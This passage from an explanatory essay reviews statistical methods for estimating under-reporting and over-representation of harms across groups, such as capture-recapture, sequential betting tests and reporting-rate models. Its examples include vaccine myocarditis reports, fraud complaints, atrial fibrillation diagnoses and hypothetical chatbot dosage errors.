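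The search would have to work equally well for both groups. Medicine doses are suitable because a program can compare the chatbot's answer with the label, provided it correctly extracts the child's weight and the medicine's strength from less fluent messages. It can't check advice about a divorce or a job this way because there is no label to compare it with. Outsiders would also need the developer's cooperation, a regulator's order or a lawsuit to see the logs. The news catalogues can't replace the logs because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed.

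### Repeat reports of the same problem

When a large branch falls on a city street, several residents may report it. The first report proves that the branch is there. Liu and colleagues use the number of further reports before an inspector arrives to work out how quickly reports come in about a known problem, and so how readily residents of the neighbourhood report problems.

Their model assumes that reports about a given type of problem arrive at random at a constant average rate. The estimate of that rate is

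reporting rate = later reports ÷ total time between first report and inspection

and the average delay before the first report is 1 divided by the rate.

Suppose fallen branches in one neighbourhood waited a combined 500 days between first report and inspection, and residents sent 100 further reports in that time. The rate is 0.2 reports a day, so the average reporting delay is five days. A second neighbourhood with 25 further reports over 500 days has a rate of 0.05 a day and an average delay of 20 days. If branches lie in the street for ten days before somebody clears them, the chance that nobody reports a given branch is e^(−0.2 × 10), or 14%, in the first neighbourhood and e^(−0.05 × 10), or 61%, in the second. The probability that a branch is reported is therefore 86% in the first and 39% in the second, calculated without estimating how many branches fell.

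The counting period must begin after the first report, because nobody knows when the branch fell. It also can't end just before the second report, since the count would then always be zero. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details so that they could remove repeat calls from the same person, which might only reflect impatience.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and about roads and water in Chicago. People reported hazardous problems faster than minor ones. In New York, reporting was also faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents. Liu and colleagues tested their estimates against reports made after storms, when the time of the damage was roughly known.

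The method can't account for differences between problems that the data don't record. If half of a neighbourhood's fallen branches lie on busy streets and half behind a warehouse, nearly all the reports will be about the ones on busy streets. The reporting rate will look high, and there will appear to be no branches behind the warehouse.

Private conversations with chatbots rarely produce repeat reports. The mother in Ohio was the only person who saw the answer about her child's painkiller, and once she had given the dose, there was nothing left for anyone else to find. The AI Incident Database groups several reports under one incident, but most are news articles and journalists read each other's work, so the 57 reports about Westfield High School are not 57 independent sightings.

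The method might work for AI failures that persist in public, such as a city's chatbot giving everyone who asks about rent the same wrong advice. The operator could count repeat complaints in each language until it fixed the fault. Unless visitors asked the question equally often in each language, the analyst would need to adjust for the number of people who got the wrong advice. Otherwise, a language with few speakers would have few repeat complaints even if its speakers complained as readily as everyone else.

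*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses reports from neighbouring areas instead. If every district around yours reports flooding after a storm, yours probably flooded too, even if nobody there reported it. Agostini and colleagues fitted their model to reports from about the first four hours after Hurricane Ida reached New York, when only 177 of 2,221 census tracts had reported a flood. Its predictions of which tracts would report later were more accurate than those of models that didn't separate flooding from reporting.

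An analyst could try something similar with users who ask about the same medicine in different languages. If an update led to complaints in English, Spanish and French, a lack of complaints in Vietnamese would be suspicious. But software faults don't necessarily spread from one language to another the way water flows from one district to the next. The update might not have affected answers in Vietnamese, or it might have caused faults only in Vietnamese, in which case there would be no complaints in other languages to alert the analyst.

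### Comparing similar cases

Shanmugam and Pierson's method for comparing how common a condition is in different groups assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. If doctors diagnose one group less often for every combination of symptoms, the method treats the shortfall as under-diagnosis.

For AI harms, the details of a conversation would replace the symptoms:

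reports per conversation = risk for that kind of conversation × group's recording probability

The analyst fits the two factors to the records, with one set of risks for everyone and one recording probability for each group. The analyst then averages the risks over each group's conversations and divides one group's average by the other's. In the invented example below, some parents describe a medicine's strength in an unusual way that a chatbot is more likely to misread.

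| | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100,000 plain questions | 10 | 5 |
| Reports per 100,000 questions with an unusual strength | 50 | 25 |
| Share of questions with an unusual strength | 10% | 40% |
| Reports per 100,000 questions overall | 14 | 13 |

Overall, the two groups have nearly the same number of reports per question. But for each kind of question, second-language writers have half as many, so by this method their harms are estimated to be half as likely to reach the register. They also ask far more of the riskier questions. At the first-language reporting rates, their mix of questions would produce 26 reports per 100,000 questions instead of 13. First-language writers have 14, so the estimated harm per question is about 1.9 times as high for second-language writers (26 ÷ 14).

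Reading a low ratio as under-reporting assumes that both groups face the same risk. If chatbots gave second-language writers wrong doses half as often as other users for each kind of question, the reports would look the same as if half of the wrong doses they received had gone unrecorded, even though recording was equal.

Shanmugam and Pierson propose two checks that can show when some of their assumptions fail. The first compares their model with a more flexible one that lets the link between symptoms and disease differ by group. If the flexible model predicts diagnoses better, the assumptions are wrong. The second tests whether predicted diagnoses match recorded ones within each group. Neither check can rule out that a group is safer by the same proportion in every kind of case, because their model fits that pattern perfectly.

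They applied the method to women admitted to a hospital through its emergency department, using 5,544 kinds of diagnosis as the symptoms. Intimate partner violence appeared to be about twice as common among unmarried women, and more common among patients on Medicaid than among those on Medicare, who are mostly older. Earlier research had found the same patterns, which is encouraging, but nobody knows the true figures for these patients. The results also exclude women who never reached the hospital or were not admitted.

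In simulations where the true answer was known, the method's estimates were close to it, while some older techniques gave estimates more than four times too high. When the same symptoms are a stronger sign of the condition in the worse-affected group, the method underestimates the difference between groups but still correctly identifies which group is worse affected.

The assumption of equal risk may hold better for chatbots than for patients. A chatbot's answer depends only on the conversation, its instructions and anything it has stored or looked up. If the data include all of these, the user's first language should have no separate effect on the chance that the chatbot recommends a wrong dose. But a parent who reads English easily may be more likely to catch the mistake before giving the medicine, so the method is more reliable for counting wrong doses than for counting sick children.

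If the data include every word of the conversations, a model may be able to tell the user groups apart almost perfectly, leaving few conversations similar enough to compare across groups. Broad categories make more conversations comparable but can hide real differences in risk.

The method's other assumptions are less plausible. Wrong doses within a group won't all be equally likely to produce a complaint, because parents are surely more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a slight one. Some complaints will also be false, although a developer could remove most of those by reading the transcripts.

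Even if the estimates are too uncertain to publish, reviewers could use the fitted risks to decide where to look. Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on about 448,000 comments from news sites. Among comments that most raters had not called toxic, the ones the method scored as riskiest had more raters who did call them toxic. A developer could have people read the unreported conversations with the highest predicted risk in each group, which would start to provide the independent evidence that the method lacks.

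### Harms that are hard to miss

If a group's harms go unrecorded because nobody notices them, the group's shortfall in recorded harms should be smaller for harms that are hard to miss. A doctor may never check the heart rhythm of a patient who feels well, but hospitals routinely look for atrial fibrillation after a stroke caused by a blocked artery. *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* (Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to reanalyse diagnoses in US insurance claims.

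The recorded rate for Hispanic patients was 65% below that for White patients among all adults, but only 24% below among people who had recently had a stroke. For Asian patients, the gap narrowed from 46% to 22%.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much the chance of diagnosis differs between groups. The gap among all adults combines differences in disease and in diagnosis. If doctors find every case after a stroke, the gap among stroke patients reflects disease alone, so dividing the all-adult ratio by the stroke-patient ratio isolates the difference in diagnosis. For Hispanic patients, this is 0.35 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.46, so a case would be a little under half as likely to be diagnosed as one in a White patient. For Asian patients, the result is 0.54 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.69.

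But stroke patients aren't a random sample. High blood pressure also causes strokes, and if it causes more of them in one group, a smaller share of that group's stroke patients will have atrial fibrillation, even if atrial fibrillation is equally common in the group as a whole. This may help explain why the check had a different result for Black patients. In 2019, their rate of new diagnoses was 10% below the White rate among all adults and 18% below it after a stroke. The wider gap could mean that Black patients have less atrial fibrillation, that more of their strokes have other causes, or that hospitals check them less carefully for atrial fibrillation.

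Raval's fraud cases show how the check can miss real under-reporting. As the share of Black residents rose from zero to 100%, complaints per victim fell by an estimated 52% in cases with small losses and 80% in cases where victims had lost thousands of dollars. For the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents, complaints per victim fell by 76% with small losses and 47% with large ones. An analyst who relied on this check without the lists of victims might have wrongly ruled out under-reporting in Black areas, because the gap there was wider for large losses.

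Even in the cases with the largest losses, only 28 to 144 of every 1,000 victims complained. Raval's evidence on why the others did not complain is mixed. Black and Hispanic Americans were much less likely than White Americans to say that most people can be trusted, but slightly more likely to say they trusted people in government. Complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed much the same gaps as complaints to government.

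For AI incidents, an analyst could compare mild dosage errors with those that put a child in hospital. Suppose second-language writers have half as many reports of mild errors per conversation as first-language writers, but 1.2 times as many hospital cases. If every hospital case reaches the register, a mild error is about 0.42 times as likely to be recorded for second-language writers as for first-language writers (0.5 ÷ 1.2). This calculation doesn't require an audit, but it assumes that the true rates of mild and serious harm differ between the groups by the same factor.

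A child's hospital stay after a dose suggested by a chatbot is hard to miss, but doctors may never ask where the dose came from, so the chatbot's role can go unrecorded. The crash register for automated vehicles comes closer to recording both the harm and the system involved, because companies must report collisions above a certain severity and it is usually clear which system was driving. Chatbots have no equivalent register, and two or three recorded hospital cases in a group are too few for a useful comparison.

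### The overlap between two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same idea, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many harms are missing from two lists. If one list has n₁ harms, the other has n₂ and m appear on both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In an invented example, one news catalogue lists 12 harms to second-language writers, another lists 10, and 6 appear in both, so the second catalogue includes half of the first one's harms. If it also includes half of all harms to these writers, its 10 are half of a total of 20. The two catalogues together list 16 different harms, so they seem to cover 80% of the total.

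Suppose there were 40 more harms that no news outlet would ever cover, such as a child being sick for one night. Neither catalogue could include them, so the overlap would be the same. The true total would be 60 and the true coverage 27%. The formula would still give 80%, because it estimates only the harms that had some chance of appearing in each catalogue.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a harm more or less likely to be on the other. News catalogues violate this assumption because a widely reported case tends to enter both. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the result is best treated as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high, for example if parents who have called a poison centre see no point in complaining to the developer as well. Matching errors also have a large effect when there are so few cases. If the analyst missed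 two of the six matches between the lists, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30.

Comparing groups with capture-recapture requires the two lists to be related in the same way in each group. Data from Hsieh, Liao and Linker (2025), *Reported Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation Varies by Ethnicity and Presentation*, show why this can't be assumed, although the study did not use capture-recapture. It drew diagnoses for 6,775 adults from hospital records and participants' own reports. The rate of cases that appeared only in hospital records was 0.40 times as high for Chinese participants as for White participants. For cases that appeared only in self-reports, the Hispanic rate was 0.29 times the White rate. Adding self-reports raised the recorded rate most for Chinese participants and least for Hispanic participants, so the choice of lists changed how the groups compared.

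For dosage errors, comparing a complaint register with poison-centre records would work better than comparing two news catalogues. Poison-centre staff would have to ask every caller about chatbots, and the two organisations would need a lawful way to match their cases. If few cases involving second-language writers then appeared in both sources, that would be good evidence that many of their harms were missing from both. A large overlap would be weaker evidence that few were missing, because parents who never connect the illness to the dose would appear in neither source.

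### The severity of recorded cases

When people report only the worst harms in a group, its recorded cases should be more serious on average. Suppose 10% of the dosage errors recorded for first-language writers led to a hospital visit, compared with 30% of those recorded for second-language writers. Many milder errors among second-language writers may then have gone unreported.

But the same pattern can arise when both groups' errors are recorded at the same rates. In another invented example, half of serious errors and a tenth of mild ones reach the register in both groups. First-language writers have 1,000 mild errors and 20 serious ones, which produce 100 mild records and 10 serious ones. Second-language writers also have 1,000 mild errors but 60 serious ones, which produce 100 mild records and 30 serious ones. Serious cases make up 9% of the first group's records and 23% of the second's,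 only because serious errors are more common in the second group.

Data on atrial fibrillation give conflicting evidence about underdiagnosis. Tamirisa and colleagues describe a registry in which 20.4% of Black patients had severe or disabling symptoms, compared with 16.4% of White patients and 8.5% of Hispanic patients. The figure for Black patients fits the theory that doctors miss their milder cases. By the same reasoning, doctors should be finding more of the mild cases among Hispanic patients than among White patients, but insurance claims suggest that Hispanic patients are the most underdiagnosed of the groups.

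Patients may also describe similar symptoms differently, or have other illnesses that make the condition feel worse. Differences in treatment matter too if the analyst measures severity by later complications. In one study that Tamirisa and colleagues cite, the odds of receiving drugs to prevent clots were 31% lower for Black patients than for White patients, even after adjustment for income and insurance. Less treatment could lead to more strokes even with no difference in diagnosis. In the AI case, a parent might struggle to explain the overdose to an emergency operator, so a mistake of the same size would do more damage.

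News catalogues make the comparison even harder because editors prefer serious cases. If nearly every recorded harm in both groups is a death or a lawsuit, average severity will look the same however many mild harms are missing from either. A developer's complaint register should contain a wider range. Reviewers who don't know which group a parent belongs to could grade each wrong dose by how far it exceeded the label, so that the grades don't depend on how parents describe an illness or how well a child recovers. If second-language writers' complaints still involved larger overdoses, an analyst could check a sample of wrong doses from each group that nobody had complained about. Overdoses of similar size in the two samples would suggest that second-language writers report only the larger mistakes. Larger overdoses in the second-language sample would mean that the chatbot had made worse mistakes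 with that group.

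## Reading over-representation in reports as greater harm

A developer could also use its complaint register to look for groups that its chatbot harms unusually often. If people who write in a second language make up 10% of users but send 17.5% of the complaints about wrong doses (invented figures), the chatbot may be giving them more wrong doses. To infer this, the developer has to assume something about the group's reporting, whereas in a search for under-reporting it estimates the group's harm and infers the reporting from that.

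Dai and colleagues turn the idea into a statistical test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They divide a group's share of the reports by its share of everyone who could have reported, which gives 1.75 in this example. They flag the group if this ratio exceeds a threshold, β, that the analyst chooses. The test needs a register of individual reports about one system, so Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude news catalogues. It also needs accurate population shares.

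### From over-representation to relative risk

To connect reports with harm, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio:

report-to-incidence ratio = share of people who report ÷ share of people harmed

If 1% of users get a wrong dose and 0.3% of users complain about one, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.3. If there are no false reports, the ratio equals the probability that a wrong dose is recorded. If there are many, it can exceed 1.

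Their main proposition gives a lower bound on a group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, and its over-representation is at least β, then its relative risk is at least β/b.

The proof is short. Over-representation compares shares, but rearranging the fractions turns it into a comparison of reports per person:

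(group's reports ÷ all reports) ÷ (group's members ÷ all users) = (group's reports ÷ group's members) ÷ (all reports ÷ all users)

By definition, reports per person equal the report-to-incidence ratio times the rate of harm, both for the group and for all users. Dividing one by the other gives

over-representation = (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio) × relative risk

The left side is at least β and the first factor on the right is at most b, so the relative risk must be at least β/b.

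Dai and colleagues give the example of a group with an over-representation of at least 1.75, where no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above average (b = 1.25). The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user. But the reports don't show what b is. If it were 2, the same reports would guarantee a relative risk of only 0.875, and the group might be safer than average.

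The test also can't flag a group that makes up too large a share of users. A group with 60% of the users can't send more than 100% of the reports, so its over-representation can't exceed 1.67 and would never reach a threshold of 1.75.

### Why the analyst can check after every report

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data. An analyst who repeats it after every new report will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. Waiting for a fixed number of reports avoids this but delays the alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst looks.

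One of them works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the threshold. In an invented example, the group has 10% of users and β is 1.75, so the threshold is 17.5%. If the gambler risks half of the stake in the way the test prescribes, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.41 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.91. On average, the gambler breaks even if the group's true share is exactly 17.5% and loses if it is lower.

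By Ville's inequality, a gambler who never has an advantage has at most a 1 in K chance of ever multiplying the stake by K. This limit holds no matter how often the analyst looks. To keep the chance of a false alarm for a single group to at most 10%, the analyst flags the group only when the stake reaches 10 times its starting value. With 29 groups, the analyst flags a group only when its stake reaches 290 times its starting value, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 29 to at most 10%.

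If the group in the example sends 30% of the reports, its stake grows by about 4% per report and reaches 290 after about 140 reports. With 115 groups, the stake would have to reach 1,150, which takes about 180 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets based on the reports so far.

Dai and colleagues also test a simpler approach that flags a group when its share of reports exceeds the threshold by a wide enough margin. One version uses a margin that is valid for any number of reports. The other uses a narrower margin that is valid only when there are many reports, so it needs a minimum number before it can flag a group. With any of the tests, the analyst can start with a low β and rerun the test on the same reports with higher values to see how strong the over-representation is.

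These guarantees assume that reports arrive independently. Publicity can violate this assumption, but Dai and colleagues say that other sequential models could relax it. Small groups also take longer to flag. A group with 0.5% of users and 1.5% of reports is over-represented threefold, like the group in the example, but flagging it with the same bets would take about 3,300 reports. Only about 50 of those would come from the group's members, and waiting for them accounts for most of the delay.

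### Myocarditis in young men

Dai and colleagues first applied the tests to real reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system. Patients may report voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, then ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. The table shows how many reports each test needed before it flagged men aged 18 to 29, the first group that every test flagged.

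| Threshold β | Count test, large samples only | Count test, any sample size | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 between 8 May and 6 June, after 241 to 612 reports. US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk, so the tests identified the right groups.

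How quickly the tests raised an alarm depended partly on the order of the reports. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times and used a β of 2, the large-sample count test had raised an alarm by the hundredth report in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 shuffles, and the any-sample count test in about 20. The researchers also knew to look at myocarditis, but someone monitoring the reports in early 2021 would have had to choose it from many possible side effects. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' early case reports could have prompted that choice.

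The formal conclusion is weaker than the result suggests. To choose β, Dai and colleagues used a second proposition, which gives a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm:

rate of harm ≥ (β − F) ÷ (T − F)

T is how often harmed members of the group report, and F is how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for everyone. T must be larger than F. The analysis assumed that F was at most 2, so false reports alone can't explain a group exceeding a β of 2, but this shows only that the group's rate of harm is above zero.

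The formula can also give surprisingly high rates. In another of the paper's examples, β is 1.5, F is 1 and T is 2, which implies that at least half of the group was harmed. But a T of 2 means that harmed people are only twice as likely to report as the average person. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 and almost no reports are false, harmed people are about 1,000 times as likely to report as the average person. With T at 1,000 and F at 0, the same β implies that at least 0.15% of the group was harmed.

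Unlike the manufacturers' O/E analyses, the test doesn't account for the cases of myocarditis that would have occurred without a vaccine. If young men were more prone to myocarditis anyway, they would be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. This matters less for a chatbot's errors about children's doses, which can occur only when parents ask the chatbot.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

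The second experiment tested what happens when many reports are wrong. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took the records of about 183,000 people who had applied to three large lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income.

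Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first simulation, the share of refused applicants who complained rose from 10% of those with the worst debt levels to 90% of those with healthy ones. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, which Dai and colleagues consider unlikely, the share fell from 90% of those with the worst debt levels to 10% of those with healthy ones. The table shows how many complaints the betting test needed on average to flag its first group, with that group's average true relative risk in brackets.

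| Threshold β | Healthy finances complain most | Everyone refused complains | Poor finances complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The betting test consistently flagged groups whose rate of wrongful refusals was well above average. But it flagged groups soonest when the complaints were least reliable, so a quick flag does not mean the evidence is strong.

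The large-sample count test was faster but less dependable. With a β of 1.6, and with poor finances making complaints more likely, it flagged a group after 271 complaints on average, and the flagged groups' average relative risk was only 1.05. This figure is odd because the average was 1.47 with a β of 1.4 and 1.58 with a β of 1.8. It may be a fluke or an error in the table, but it is consistent with the main proposition. Dai and colleagues wanted to detect relative risks of at least 1.2, so using a β of 1.6 meant assuming that b was no more than 1.33. In that simulation, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so the guaranteed relative risk was only 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or 0.59.

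Dai and colleagues consider their assumptions about b generally reasonable, partly because few groups had such extreme ratios. In the same simulation, 95% of groups had a ratio no more than 1.8 times the average. The rarity of extreme ratios offers limited reassurance, because the test flags groups with unusually many complaints and is therefore more likely to flag those that complain unusually readily.

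Even in the simulation where every refused applicant complained, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. Suppose that two groups of equal size each have 100 wrongful refusals, but one also has 100 justified refusals and the other has 300 (invented numbers). If everyone refused complains, the first group sends two complaints per wrongful refusal and the second sends four, so the second looks twice as badly treated although both suffered the same harm. A register of chatbot complaints would have the same problem if one group more often complained about correct doses.

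### The groups that complain less

In these simulations, the chance that a refused applicant complained depended only on finances, so no group complained less because its members distrusted the process or didn't know about it. Raval's fraud cases show what the test might do when such differences exist, because the customer data give the true number of victims. The table compares per-head figures for majority-Black zip codes with the national average, using all US residents as the population.

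| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per victim | Above a β of 1.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (payday loan applicants) | 2.62 | 1.82 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Platinum (payday loan applicants) | 2.85 | 1.42 | 0.50 | No |
| PHLG (imposter scams) | 2.20 | 2.45 | 1.11 | Yes |

Victims were most over-represented in the Platinum case, the only one of the three in which complaints fell below the threshold. In four other cases, majority-Black areas had about the average number of victims but at least 13% fewer complaints per victim, so those areas would look slightly safer than average under the test.

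To adjust for differences in how often people complain, Raval counts complaints from the typical majority-Black zip code about twice as much as those from the median zip code. Doubling the complaints from majority-Black zip codes in the Platinum case gives an over-representation of about 2.8, which is almost exactly right, but in the PHLG case it gives 4.9, more than twice the true figure. A reporting rate estimated from other frauds can therefore be a poor guide to a new fraud, and would probably be an even poorer guide to complaints about chatbots.

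Real complaints about loans also look different from the simulated ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) compared complaints from US neighbourhoods between 2018 and 2020. Residents of the neighbourhoods with the largest share of White residents were more than twice as likely to complain about getting a loan as residents of those with the largest share of Black residents. A test based on these complaints would not flag the Black neighbourhoods, although The Markup's analysis suggests that Black applicants were treated worse.

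But the bureau divided complaints by the number of residents, including those who never applied for a loan and so couldn't be refused one. The same report describes a study by Begley and Purnanandam that adjusted for the amount of mortgage lending in each area and found more mortgage complaints in areas with lower incomes and larger minority populations. The study covered earlier years and complaints about fraud, mis-selling and poor service, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the choice of population could decide which group the test flags.

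In their later paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues say they know of no public reporting scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They do describe a Mozilla study that used a browser extension in 2020 and 2021 to collect information about YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla found that the problem of regretted videos was worst for non-English speakers. That may well be true, but if non-English speakers were also more willing to report a video they regretted, the difference in harm would be smaller than it appeared.

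### One ratio, two unknowns

Over-representation is itself an O/E ratio whose transferred rate comes from all users instead of a reference group. If a register holds 1,000 complaints and a group has 10% of users, E is 100. If the group sent 175 of the complaints, its O/E ratio is 1.75, the same as its over-representation. Analysts investigate high ratios when looking for excess harm and low ones when looking for under-reporting, but in either case they can't tell from the ratio alone whether it reflects how much harm occurred or how much of it was reported.

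In the invented cases below, relative reporting means the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average.

| Relative risk | Relative reporting | Over-representation | Search for excess harm (β = 1.75) | Search for under-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Misses the harm | Correct suspicion |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Correctly raises no alarm | False suspicion |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Misses the harm | Misses the under-reporting |
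| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.875 | Correct alarm | Correctly raises no suspicion |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | False alarm | Correctly raises no suspicion |

The group in the first row suffers 50% more harm than average and is half as likely to report it. Its over-representation is 0.75, so a threshold above 1 would not flag it, and more reports would only make that estimate more precise.

The chatbot example with audits has the same pattern. Second-language writers had 800,000 of the 4.8 million conversations, or 16.7%, and sent 9 of the 69 reports, or 13%. Their over-representation is therefore 0.78, which doesn't suggest excess harm. But the audits found that they received wrong doses at 1.71 times the average rate, and that each wrong dose was 0.46 times as likely as average to be reported. Multiplying 1.71 by 0.46 gives about the same 0.78.

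An alarm supports a finding of greater harm if the analyst can set a ceiling, b, on how readily the group reports. Ruling out greater harm requires a floor instead. If second-language writers report at least half as readily as the average user, an over-representation of 0.78 means that their relative risk is at most 1.57. To show that they suffer no more harm than average, the analyst would need evidence that they report at least 0.78 times as readily as the average user, which a lack of alarms does not provide.

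The analyst could get a ceiling or a floor from lists of known victims or from repeat reports of the same problem. In their later paper, Dai and colleagues also suggest verifying some of the reports. This would help set the ceiling by showing how many reports are false, but it wouldn't provide a floor because it can't find people who never reported.

Looking for under-reporting instead requires outside evidence about harm, such as an audit of each group's failure rate. If an audit shows that a group's relative risk is at least 1.5, and the group's over-representation in reports is 0.75, then its relative reporting can't be more than 0.5. This reverses the main proposition, using a limit on harm in place of the limit on reporting.

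An analyst can't use the same reports to estimate both how often each group reports harm and how much harm it experiences. If the analyst estimates each group's reporting rate by assuming that all groups are harmed equally, and then uses those rates to correct the reports, every group's relative risk will come out as exactly 1.
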